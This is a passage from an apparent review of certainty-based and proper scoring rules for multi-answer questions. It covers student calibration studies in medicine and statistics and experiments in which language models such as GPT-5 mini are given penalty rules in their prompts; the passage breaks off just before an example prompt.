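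$$F(x)=x+\ln(1-x)+\ln\frac{k}{k-1}-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

At 100% the formula would give an infinite penalty. Karlsson and Lunander therefore allow confidences with only two decimals, such as 0.99, and set the mark for a wrong answer at 100% to the highest whole number that still makes 99% the better choice for a student who is 99% sure. That mark is −5 for questions with two, three or four alternatives. When $k$ is 4, claiming 100% is the better choice only for a student who is at least 99.26% sure.

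| Stated confidence (mark if right) | Mark if wrong, two alternatives | Mark if wrong, four alternatives | Expected mark if honest, two alternatives | Expected mark if honest, four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | | −0.08 | | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | −0.62 | −0.36 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | −0.81 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | −1.12 | −0.86 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
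| 0.90 | −1.71 | −1.45 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | −2.35 | −2.09 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | −3.92 | −3.66 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each option on a multi-answer question is either correct or not, so the columns for two alternatives apply however many options the list has. An option with a confidence of 0.30 becomes the verdict "false" with a confidence of 0.70. In the running example, the expected marks are 0.52, 0.11, 0.25 and 1.00, which total 1.88.

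Overstating confidence can reduce a student's expected mark much more than understating it. On a question with four alternatives, a student who is right 80% of the time expects 0.47 marks by stating 80%. Stating 60% lowers this to 0.41, and stating 100% lowers it to −0.20.

The rule also rewards gains in knowledge unevenly. With four alternatives, an honest student gains 0.09 expected marks by going from 50% to 60% confidence and 0.33 by going from 90% to 100%. The rule is proper either way, so whether an exam should reward the last step so much more depends on the exam's purpose.

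### How hard the rules punish confident errors

The table compares the rules on one scale, where a guess at 50% has an expected mark of 0 and a right answer with full certainty earns 1. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, scaled exam results in a similar way. Converting a certainty-based mark to the table's scale means subtracting 0.5 and then dividing by 2.5. The quadratic mark becomes 1 minus four times the squared error, and the logarithmic mark becomes 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct verdict. Karlsson and Lunander's rule for two alternatives is already on this scale. Each cell gives the mark for a right verdict, then for a wrong one.

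| Confidence in the verdict | Certainty-based | Quadratic | Karlsson–Lunander | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 / −0.20 | 0.36 / −0.44 | 0.60 / −0.62 | 0.26 / −0.32 |
| 75% | 0.60 / −1.00 | 0.75 / −1.25 | 0.75 / −0.94 | 0.58 / −1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 / −2.60 | 0.96 / −2.24 | 0.90 / −1.71 | 0.85 / −2.32 |
| 99% | 1.00 / −2.60 | 1.00 / −2.92 | 0.99 / −3.92 | 0.99 / −5.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 / −2.60 | 1.00 / −3.00 | 1.00 / −5.00 | 1.00 / no limit |

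The penalties are fairly similar up to 90% confidence, where Karlsson and Lunander's is the mildest. Above 90%, the certainty-based marking penalty stays constant, the quadratic penalty levels off at 3, and the logarithmic penalty keeps growing.

The difference matters for models because they often state near-maximum confidence. Suppose a model gives twenty verdicts at 100% confidence and gets nineteen right, when it could have stated 95% each time. Under the quadratic rule, the exaggeration lowers its average mark only from 0.81 to 0.80. Under Karlsson and Lunander's rule, the average falls from 0.78 to 0.70. Certainty-based marking gives 0.82 in both cases, because 95% and 100% both count as "high". Under the logarithmic rule, the single error at 100% confidence makes the average minus infinity.

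The logarithmic rule therefore works well when the difference between 95% and 99.9% matters, but confidences must be limited to a range, such as 1% to 99%. The quadratic rule is safer when the answer key may contain errors, because one wrong entry can't outweigh a hundred correct ones.

Certainty-based marking is a rough, capped version of the logarithmic rule. Its six possible marks, from 3 to −6, are approximately linear in the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the right verdict. Gardner-Medwin chose them partly because information theory uses that logarithm to measure knowledge.

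### Adding the marks over the options

A multi-answer question needs one proper rule per option and a way to combine the marks. Adding them up is enough, even when the options are correlated. Let $q_i$ be the stated confidence in option $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the student really believes. As before, $Y_i$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. Write $S(q_i,Y_i)$ for the mark. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on one another, so

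$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i S(q_i,Y_i)\Big]=\sum_i\big[p_i\,S(q_i,1)+(1-p_i)\,S(q_i,0)\big].$$

Each term on the right depends only on the student's stated confidence $q_i$ in one option and their true belief $p_i$ about it, so correlations between options don't matter. Because $S$ is proper, each term is highest when $q_i=p_i$. The student can choose every $q_i$ freely, so the total is highest when they report their true belief about every option.

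The running example, where the options are strongly correlated, confirms this. Under certainty-based marking, the replies "A true, high", "B true, low", "C false, middle" and "D false, high" earn 8 marks if the key is {A}, 9 if it is {A,B}, −4 if it is {B,C} and 5 if it is {A,B,C}. Weighted by the probabilities of the keys, the expected total is

$$0.40\times 8+0.30\times 9+0.15\times(-4)+0.15\times 5=6.05,$$

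the same as when each option was treated alone.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call such a sum a composite score. An honest report of the whole joint distribution also gets the best expected score, but other reports can tie with it unless the separate parts determine that distribution. Per-option confidences don't determine it, so any belief about answer keys that gives the options 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0 earns the same expected total, and you can't tell from the mark whether the student knows that A and C rarely occur together.

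The examiner may also weight the options. In content moderation, for example, a threat could count five times as much as offensive language. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) states the general principle for weighted sums of proper rules and notes that this principle is as old as proper rules. The examiner must fix the weights in advance, independently of the stated confidences.

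One existing way to score classifiers with several labels is to add up the logarithmic losses of the individual labels. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) credits this to Read and colleagues (2011) and describes it as an exception, since most comparisons of such classifiers ignore confidence.

Three common changes to the set-up remove the guarantee:

- **A floor at zero.** Some examiners don't let a negative total on one question reduce the marks from others. If the −4 in the example becomes 0, the honest reply expects 6.65 marks. Raising the certainty on C from middle to high now expects 6.75, because the floor absorbs the worst losses.
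- **A pass mark.** The proof assumes that the student wants the highest expected total. If the question is worth passing only with 10 marks, the honest reply always fails, since it earns 9 at most. Choosing high for all four options earns 12 if the key is {A,B}, so it passes 30% of the time.
- **A fixed total for the confidences.** If the four numbers must add up to 1, the student can't choose them freely. Under the quadratic rule, the best reply is then 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 and 0, which badly understates the confidence in all three plausible options.

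Correlation between the options does affect how much the total varies. In the example, if the key is {B,C}, the verdicts on A and C are both wrong. The standard deviation of the total is 4.4 marks, compared with 3.7 if the options were independent, so a single question is a noisier measure than four unrelated statements. Averaging over more questions reduces the noise.

### Negative marking and elimination scoring

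Many exams penalise wrong answers without asking students how confident they are. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) found 21 ways of marking single-answer questions in 258 publications. In the classic form of negative marking, which they trace to Holzinger in 1924, a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of alternatives. Blind guessing has an expected mark of zero, and answering raises the expected mark of anyone whose best guess has a more than $1/k$ chance of being right.

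Under negative marking, an answer shows only that the student's confidence in it is above a threshold, which is 25% with four alternatives. Karlsson and Lunander compare two imaginary students who each get 90% of twenty such questions right. One states 90% confidence and the other, underestimating their knowledge, states 80%. Under Karlsson and Lunander's rule, the first student's expected mark is 13.4 and the second's is 12.7. Under negative marking, both have an expected mark of 17.3. Some examiners may prefer negative marking because they think an exam should measure only knowledge of the subject, not how well students judge their own knowledge.

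The examiner can move the threshold by changing the penalty. If a wrong answer loses $c$ marks, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

On true/false statements, a penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold at 50%. Students always have at least 50% confidence in the verdict they prefer, so leaving a blank is never better than answering. Penalties of 2 and 3, which also appear in the review, raise the threshold to 67% and 75%. Giving credit for blanks has a similar effect. Under one rule in the review, a blank earns 0.7 marks and an error earns −1, so a student should answer only if they are more than 85% confident.

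Elimination scoring asks the student to cross out wrong alternatives. In the usual version for single-answer questions with $k$ alternatives, each wrong alternative crossed out earns 1 mark, and crossing out the right one loses $k-1$. Crossing out an alternative raises the student's expected mark when its probability of being right is below $1/k$. A student with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 would cross out the last two. The examiner sees partial knowledge that an ordinary answer would hide, but can't tell that the student favours the first alternative over the second.

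On multi-answer questions, an examiner could combine the two methods by letting the student mark each option as true, false or blank, with 1 mark for a right verdict and −3 for a wrong one. In the running example, the student would mark A true and D false and leave B and C blank. This shows that the student's confidence that an option is true is above 75% for A, below 25% for D, and in between for B and C. That may be enough for a reviewer to decide which options to check, but not to calculate a calibration error.

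### Marking rules in use for multi-answer questions

Research on marking multi-answer questions has mostly focused on how much credit to give for partly correct replies. Kanzow and colleagues applied 41 marking methods to the same dental exam replies. On 828 replies to Multiple-True-False items, the average mark ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 across methods. Giving equal credit for each correct verdict produced an average of 0.86, while giving credit only when every verdict was correct produced 0.51. On Pick-N items, where students knew how many options were correct, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.98.

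The software required a verdict on every Multiple-True-False statement, so the replies lack the information a blank would give. With equal credit per verdict, the best strategy is to accept every option held with more than 50% confidence, so the examiner can't distinguish 51% from 99%. Under exact-match scoring, rejecting such an option can be better, as with B in the running example.

Certainty-based marking can supply the missing information if students state a certainty for each option. Gardner-Medwin's medical exams came close to this format. They had 250 to 300 true/false questions, in groups of five on related topics, and students gave a separate certainty for each answer.

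The teaching platform Moodle offers certainty-based marking but asks for only one certainty per question. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* advises against this marking for questions with several responses, because a student may know the capital of Ukraine but be unsure about that of Belarus. Moodle also doesn't penalize the wrong part of a reply that earns partial credit. For half credit, it halves the mark for a right answer, giving 0.5 at low certainty and 1.5 at high certainty, so a student who is sure of earning some credit should always choose high. Entering each option as its own true/false question avoids both problems.

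## How students behave when their confidence is marked

Under a proper marking rule, a student who wants the highest expected mark does best by reporting their true confidence. Students may care more about passing, beating their classmates or not losing marks, and each of these aims can change which report is best for them. Even so, in most exam studies the typical student's stated confidence matches their results fairly well. These studies used single-answer questions or true/false statements, and the true/false statements are more similar to multi-answer questions.

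### When honesty costs marks or passes

Suppose an exam has ten independent true/false statements and a pass mark of 8. Under certainty-based marking, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the certainty level the student chose, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. One student is 60% sure of every answer and another is 90% sure, and both judge their chances correctly. Each student chooses one certainty level for the whole exam.

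| Certainty chosen | 60% sure: expected mark | 60% sure: chance of passing | 90% sure: expected mark | 90% sure: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 17% | 9 | 93% |
| Middle | 4 | 38% | 16 | 99% |
| High | −6 | 17% | 21 | 93% |

The honest choice is low certainty for the first student and high for the second, and these choices also give the best expected marks. But both students are more likely to pass if they choose middle certainty, because seven right answers then earn 8 marks, compared with 7 at low certainty and 3 at high. The same pass mark therefore gives the weak student a reason to overstate their confidence and the strong student a reason to understate theirs.

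A dislike of losses also changes the best report. If losing a mark feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, middle certainty is worth $2p-4(1-p)=6p-4$ to the student and high certainty is worth $15p-12$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. The point for switching from low to middle certainty rises from 67% to 80%, and the point for switching from middle to high rises from 80% to 89%. A student who is 85% sure therefore chooses middle certainty instead of high. Under Karlsson and Lunander's continuous rule, the same dislike halves the odds that the student should state, so someone who is 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) would state 67% (odds of 2 to 1).

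Students can also exploit a marking rule if they control whether the answer is right. *Methods of self-assessment of confidence for secondary school maths students* (2023) discusses schemes in which students solve a problem and then state how likely their solution is to be correct. A student who correctly predicts that their solution is wrong gets full marks for self-assessment. In one version, a right answer also earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1. Even then, a student with less than a 20% chance of being right gains slightly by changing the answer to one that is surely wrong and reporting that it is wrong. Rating the options on a fixed list doesn't have this problem, because students can't change which options are correct.

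### The medical exams at University College London

Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 of his true/false exams, each taken by more than 300 first- or second-year medical students. The students had practised the scheme in self-assessments and mock tests with detailed feedback. He marked the same answers by certainty and by the number right. For each method, he correlated students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. The table gives the average correlations.

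| Score on one half | Score on the other half | Whole class | Bottom third of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | Number right | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based | Number right | 0.829 | 0.460 |
| Certainty-based | Certainty-based | 0.859 | 0.560 |

Certainty-based scores were more consistent than counts of right answers, especially among the weakest students, where pass-fail decisions are made. The correlation between the two halves of the test was 0.859 with certainty-based scores and 0.814 with counts of right answers. By the standard formula for test length, each half would need about 39% more questions for counts of right answers to reach 0.859.

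The scores could be consistent without measuring only knowledge, because a bold student is probably bold on both halves, which could raise the figures in the last row. Boldness is less able to explain the middle row, where certainty on one half predicts the plain number of right answers on the other. Without random error, the estimated correlation between the two kinds of score would be 0.829 divided by the square root of 0.859 × 0.814, or 0.99, so they measure almost the same thing for the whole class. In the bottom third the estimate is 0.94, which leaves more room for boldness or skill in self-assessment to affect the mark.

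Most students' results fell within the right range for each certainty level. When a student's results didn't match a level, Gardner-Medwin raised the score to what the better-fitting level would have earned, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration alone. The adjustment averaged 1.2%. It exceeded 2% for overconfidence in 3.1% of papers and for underconfidence in 18%. Serious underconfidence was therefore much more common than serious overconfidence, as it would be if students disliked losing marks.

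The correlations in the table come from the adjusted scores, so they hide some of the effect of poor calibration. The adjustment also weakens the incentive to be calibrated. A student who expects it still gains by separating surer answers from less sure ones, but has less reason to care whether "high" means above 80%.

### A continuous scale in a statistics course

Karlsson and Lunander tried their continuous rule on 126 students in a basic statistics course, 90% of those registered. The test had 20 single-answer questions with four alternatives each. The students had a 15-minute introduction and a printed table of the penalty for each confidence level from 25% to 100%.

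The typical student was well calibrated overall. The median difference between a student's average confidence and their share of right answers was 0.9 percentage points, but individual students ranged from 28 points underconfident to 49 points overconfident.

Karlsson and Lunander fitted a curve for each student that predicts the chance of being right from the stated confidence. The median student's stated confidence was too high at the high end and too low at the low end. Each curve is based on at most 20 answers, so it is rough.

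They also used the curves to estimate what each student would have scored with perfect self-knowledge. The median loss from poor self-assessment was about 1.1 marks on a 20-mark test, and a quarter of the students lost 0.32 marks or less. One student lost 41.67 marks, which is possible because every wrong answer at 100% confidence loses 5 marks.

Students earned extra points on their final exam according to their rank on the test. The best fifth got five points, the next fifth four, and so on down to one point for the worst fifth. A student who expected to finish near the bottom therefore had little to lose by claiming certainty. This may have contributed to the overstatement, although the study had no comparison group with a different reward.

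### Two opposite patterns

*Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* (Wu, Vanerum and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite pattern in 334 first-year physiotherapy students who took six multiple-choice exams. These students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. The paper's analysis suggests that they avoided risk when their chances were good and sought it when their chances were poor. It used prospect theory, a model of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people give probabilities too much or too little weight.

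Karlsson and Lunander point out that their test had no pass mark, unlike the exams in the physiotherapy study. As the ten-statement example shows, a pass mark can make strong students more cautious and weak students bolder, which fits the physiotherapy results.

Both patterns could also appear in the same group of students for a statistical reason. Wu and colleagues measured the certainty students reported at each estimated chance of being right, while Karlsson and Lunander measured how often students were right at each level of stated confidence. Suppose half of a student's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 60% chance, but the student states the wrong one of these numbers for a third of the answers in each half. When the true chance is 90%, the average stated confidence is 80%, which looks like understatement. When the student states 90%, the average chance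 of being right is also 80%, which looks like overstatement. At 60%, both averages are 70%, so the first comparison looks like overstatement and the second looks like understatement.

Random error in the reports can therefore explain part of the conflict without any change in attitude to risk. Someone who has to act on a stated confidence needs to know how often answers given with that confidence are right, so Karlsson and Lunander's direction is the relevant one for them.

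### Whether the mark measures boldness

The main objection to these schemes is that two students with the same knowledge can get different marks because one is bolder. Students notice this too. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj gave 89 fifth-year medical students in Ljubljana a practice exam of 20 single-answer questions (*The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, 2022). In the written comments, the most common worry was that someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade. Including certainty hardly changed the average score (80.4%, against 79.8% for accuracy alone), but it changed many students' rankings.

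Defenders of the schemes reply that knowing when you may be wrong is part of knowing a subject. Gardner-Medwin considers confident belief in a wrong answer far worse than recognising that you don't know. *Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education* (Remesal, García-Mínguez and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about professional work, where mistaken certainty leads to bad decisions. This reply is convincing for a future doctor's diagnoses, but less so when a student knows how likely an answer is to be right and chooses a lower confidence level only out of fear of the penalty.

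Another reply is that scores under ordinary negative marking also depend on boldness, often more heavily. Gardner-Medwin argues that fixed negative marking on true/false questions, with 1 mark gained or lost, harms students who are diffident or take advice against guessing too literally. A student who is 75% sure of a statement but leaves it blank under fixed marking loses half a mark on average, out of a maximum of 1. Under certainty-based marking, middle confidence is the best choice for that student, and choosing low or high instead loses a quarter of a mark on average, out of a maximum of 3.

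A very cautious student can still do badly, because choosing low loses marks when the student knows the answer well. At 95% confidence, choosing low instead of high lowers the expected score by 1.6 marks, and a student who always chooses low can score at most a third of the maximum.

How much this matters in practice depends on the exam. In the London exams, the two kinds of score agreed almost perfectly once random error was removed. In the Swedish test, scores under the continuous rule correlated only 0.83 with those the same answers would have earned under ordinary negative marking. The estimated correlation rises to 0.93 with perfect self-assessment. It isn't surprising that boldness affected the London students' scores less, because they had practised, answered more than ten times as many questions, faced milder penalties at the top of the scale and had their scores adjusted.

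An examiner can also report knowledge and self-assessment separately, as Karlsson and Lunander do with their estimated scores. Separate scores don't help someone who wants to know how sure the student really is of each answer. If a student states 67%, the examiner can't tell from that one answer whether the student is 67% sure, or is 80% sure and afraid of the penalty.

### Gender and blank answers

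Much of the worry about boldness concerns women, because they left more questions blank when ordinary negative marking penalized wrong answers, according to studies cited by De Laet (2016). De Laet also cites work by Bond and colleagues on elimination scoring in the life sciences, which found less anxiety, better performance and no gender bias.

Studies of certainty-based marking mostly find no disadvantage for women. In an early trial of voluntary practice on true/false questions, Gardner-Medwin compared 77 sessions by men with 30 by women. The men chose high certainty for 58% of the questions and the women for 31%, but their accuracy at that level was similar (82% for men and 85% for women). The men also had more right answers overall (71% against 64%), which explains most of the difference in certainty.

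In that trial, men accounted for 14 of the 15 most overconfident sessions. If overconfidence were equally likely in men's and women's sessions, a split at least this lopsided towards men would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The men also used the higher confidence levels more often, so any overconfidence was easier to detect in their sessions.

Later studies found no gender difference in practice tests or graded exams. Remesal and colleagues found none in the scores, response times or certainty of 258 students in Barcelona who took three practice tests. Lumbeeck (2025), in *Certainty-Based Marking*, combined a questionnaire with the exam results of 316 first-year students in medicine, economics and rehabilitation sciences at Hasselt University in Belgium. Men and women did not differ significantly in exam scores, in the accuracy of their self-assessment or in their tendency to over-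 or underestimate themselves.

Karlsson and Lunander's study is the exception. The women in their statistics course overstated high confidence more than the men did, but they also scored lower on average, and the authors say that accounting for this might have changed the result. On balance, the evidence is against a general bias, but it doesn't rule one out for students who meet a harsh scale for the first time.

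Some students leave questions blank even when an honest answer would not lower their expected mark. Under Karlsson and Lunander's rule, a student with any knowledge has a positive expected mark from an honest answer. The median student still left 10% of the questions blank, and one student left 45%. In Gardner-Medwin's early trial, students skipped 7% of the questions, although a wrong answer at low certainty loses no marks.

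### Practice and feedback

These studies give little direct evidence that calibration improves with practice. Students in the early London trial were already well calibrated on average, with 56% of their answers right at low certainty, 71% at middle and 83% at high. Each figure lies within the range where that certainty level is the best choice. The later exam students had practised much more and were also well calibrated, but there was no unpractised group for comparison. The statistics students, who had 15 minutes of preparation, were close to well calibrated on average, although some of them were far off.

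Remesal and colleagues followed students through three ten-question practice tests that used certainty-based marking and were held about a month apart. The tests did not count towards grades. Students who had a first degree improved from an average of 4.2 marks out of 30 on the first test to 10.5 on the third. The average for those without one fell from 7.1 to 6.2, and they shifted towards choosing low certainty.

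Remesal and colleagues suggest that the less experienced students may have chosen low certainty to avoid negative marks, or to get a total between 1 and 10 that looked like a familiar school grade. Either would be strategic reporting, even though nothing was at stake. But the students may also have been truly unsure. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because they combine knowledge with self-assessment, and only 18% of the students who started the study completed all three tests and the questionnaire.

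In the Hasselt study, neither the amount nor the clarity of instruction in the scheme made a significant difference to results. Students who had received advice from others assessed themselves more accurately. Educational background mattered more, and students from the academic track of secondary school did better on all three measures than those from the more technical track. The students weren't assigned to different kinds of preparation, so these are only correlations.

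Students who know more don't always assess themselves more accurately. Karlsson and Lunander found a modest positive correlation of 0.33 between knowledge and self-assessment. In Ljubljana, however, the weakest and strongest students assessed themselves least accurately, and those in the middle did best. Smrkolj and colleagues suspect that the top scorers were partly lucky. A student who correctly judges an answer to be uncertain and then happens to get it right will look underconfident on a short test.

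### Effects on studying

Teachers often use certainty-based marking to help students notice gaps in their knowledge. *Certainty rating in pre-and post-tests of study modules* cites student evaluations suggesting that it encourages reflection and makes students more aware of what they are unsure about, though this does not necessarily mean that they learn more.

Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, tested this marking method with 389 first-year students on a cell biology course in the Netherlands. The course had 13 computer practice modules. For the modules on chromatin and DNA replication, each student used certainty-based marking in one and the ordinary version of the other, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the final exam questions about each topic.

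Certainty-based marking had no effect on the students' exam scores. Students who were confidently wrong saw a message in the software that they might have a misconception and should speak to the instructor, but they didn't ask for help more often. Their conversations with instructors did last longer, with a median of 110 seconds instead of 90.

The study was a weak test of what certainty-based marking can do. Most students worked in pairs or threes, each student used the scheme in only one module, and only 11 of the 88 exam questions covered the two topics. Using the scheme throughout a course might have a larger effect, but the study gives no evidence that it would.

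The students were divided too. Of the 159 who answered a survey, 43% wanted certainty-based marking in future modules and 33% did not. Forty percent thought it had helped them assess themselves, but only 23% expected it to improve their exam scores.

### Why the schemes remain rare

Few students encounter certainty-based marking, although software is no longer much of an obstacle, since Moodle offers it for free. In the Dutch survey, 94% of respondents had no experience of it, and in Ljubljana only one student who answered the questionnaire had used it before. Smrkolj and colleagues write that only a small number of faculties use it in their teaching.

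Fear of the penalties is one reason. In Ljubljana, 94% of those who answered found the scheme useful and 78% fair, but several said it would increase their stress in a graded exam. Most wanted more practice before it counted towards grades. In the Hasselt study, students who reported more stress or more difficulty with the scheme had worse results. The stress might have lowered their performance, or weaker students might have found the exam more stressful.

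Certainty ratings can also take time. Smrkolj and colleagues cite a study by Schoendorfer and Emmett in which 67% of the medical students said the exam took them longer, and 30% found it a waste of time to think about their certainty. These are the students' impressions. Remesal and colleagues measured response times but had no test without certainty ratings for comparison.

Confidence marking may not be worth the effort for an examiner who only wants to rank students. Karlsson and Lunander cite several studies, including Barr and Burke (2013), in which certainty-based scores correlated strongly with the number of right answers. *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ* reports a wider spread of scores than on the faculty's standard exam, which makes ties less common. But heavy penalties can also widen the spread, so a wider spread alone doesn't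 show that the ranking is better. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo) found that the results depended on the subject of the test and that no method was best throughout.

Examiners can credit partial knowledge without using negative marks. Otoyo and Bush tested one such method in *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, using single-answer questions with four options. A student can bet entirely on one option or split the bet equally between two. This avoids the deductions that caused concern in earlier versions, but it gives the examiner much less detail than a probability for each option.

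Karlsson and Lunander also warn that their students were unusually well prepared, because they had already studied probability and expected values. Other students might need much more preparation before they could use a continuous scale in an exam that counts. A language model can receive the full marking rule in its prompt, and *Check The Scoreboard* argues that models are well suited to these schemes because they don't suffer from test anxiety.

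## Putting models under a marking rule, in the prompt and in training

A user can put a language model under a marking rule by stating the rule in the prompt, but this helps only if the model works out what the rule rewards and answers accordingly. A developer can instead mark the model's replies during training and adjust the model so that replies with high marks become more likely. The trained model then doesn't need to reason about the rule or even have it in the prompt. Nearly all the evidence comes from single-answer questions, but one training study includes medical cases with several correct diagnoses.

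### Announcing the rule to 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 models the same questions under several marking rules from education research, each explained in the prompt. The rules included negative marking, elimination scoring, certainty-based marking and point allocation. The paper sampled 1,000 single-answer questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level topics).

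Certainty-based marking hardly changed the ranking of the models. On ARC, its rank correlation with plain accuracy was 0.95, where 1 means the same order. Rewording the ordinary prompt gave 0.93, so the rule made no more difference than a change of phrasing. Point allocation changed the order more (0.86), but some of this may come from formatting. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly but scored 0 under point allocation. Even an equal split would earn some credit, so most of its replies were probably unusable.

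The close match between certainty-based marks and accuracy has a simple explanation. The published scores fit a scale on which the worst mark, −6, becomes 0 and the best, 3, becomes 1. If a model is right with frequency $a$ and always chooses high certainty, its score on this scale is

$$\frac{3a-6(1-a)+6}{9}=a.$$

The two rankings can therefore differ only if models use the lower levels, and on ARC and MMLU most models nearly always chose high. On SuperGPQA they chose low and middle more often, but not often enough. A model that always chooses low certainty can't lose marks, so it scores at least 6/9, or 0.67. Only GPT-5 (0.79), GPT-5 Mini (0.73) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.72) scored above 0.67. GPT-4.1, which got 39% of these questions right under the ordinary prompt, scored 0.41, or about −2.3 marks per question. Unreadable replies may explain some of the low scores. Still, the prompt listed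 every mark and penalty, so the models had the information they needed to work out when to choose high certainty.

Under negative marking, GPT models rarely declined to answer, while Command R+, an older open model from Cohere, declined more often than any other model on all three benchmarks. Answering raises the expected score under this rule for any model that can beat chance, so rarely declining was the better strategy.

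Comparing one model's replies under different rules also exposes contradictions. A model shouldn't eliminate the option it chose under the ordinary prompt, and it should give that option at least as many points as any other. Within a model family, larger models and those that reason before answering were generally more consistent. The same check works on multi-answer questions, where an option the model selects should have higher confidence than one it leaves out.

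Another weakness of the point-allocation results is that the prompt didn't give the formula for the Brier score, which the program used to mark the replies. The prompt stated that more weight on the correct answer means a higher score, which is also true of a rule that rewards exaggerated confidence. A model that took this literally would put all the weight on the answer it thought most likely. That would lower its score on average and make the score a poor measure of its calibration.

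### Changing the penalty

Testing whether a model acts on an announced marking rule requires changing the marks and checking whether its replies change. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024 on single-answer questions. In the most extreme case, right answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so refusing was always best. On hard science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

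The models could do the arithmetic when it was the only task. When Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a pure gamble on one of four boxes and kept the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They struggled to answer, judge their confidence and weigh the payoffs all at once. Using a separate prompt for each step helped when the penalty for errors was large. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, though refusing every question would have scored 0. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely changed the score (−3.43). When the penalty was small, the separate prompts slightly lowered the scores.

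Newer models did no better in a wider test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining. With a penalty of 10, answering has a better expected score than declining only above 91% confidence, and with a penalty of 100 only above 99%. Across ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, neither the stated confidence nor the share of questions declined changed much with the penalty. GPT-5 mini's confidence averaged 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions matched what its own confidence implied. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

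The unchanging confidence is good news for someone who wants probabilities, although Wang, Zhou and colleagues count it as part of the failure. The penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right, so changing the penalty should change the decision but not an honestly stated confidence.

A simple program can make that decision by comparing the stated confidence with the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the results of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below 0, the score for declining everything, because the program corrects the decisions but not the overconfidence, and the models gave very high confidence to too many wrong answers.

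### Rewarding "I don't know"

Models do respond to some scoring rules stated in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combined a request for a confidence, a list of scores, and five short principles about truthfulness and humility. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or when confidence is above 70%.

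GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions about obscure facts, each with one verifiable answer, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. Removing only the payoffs from the prompt raised these figures to 76% and 43%, so announcing the payoffs did make a difference.

Using a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. The threshold for answering should have risen to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When they instead left the penalty at 1 and raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40, the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%. With that reward, the model should never answer, since even a right answer scores only 1 point, yet GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before. This looks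 more like a reaction to a large reward than a calculation of expected marks, and it may explain why changing only the penalty had so little effect in the study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues.

The payoffs also seemed to improve calibration. GPT-5 mini's ECE over all questions was 0.10 with them and 0.17 without. However, when the model declined a question, the researchers asked for its best guess and how confident it was in that guess. A model that has just written "I don't know" will probably state low confidence, so the payoffs may have helped partly by making the model decline more questions.

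The prompt also had no clear advantage over a cut-off on stated confidence. With the same number of questions answered, the cut-off left fewer wrong answers for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%). The prompt was slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B.

No study seems to have announced a marking rule for each option of a multi-answer question. A prompt for certainty-based marking could look like this:

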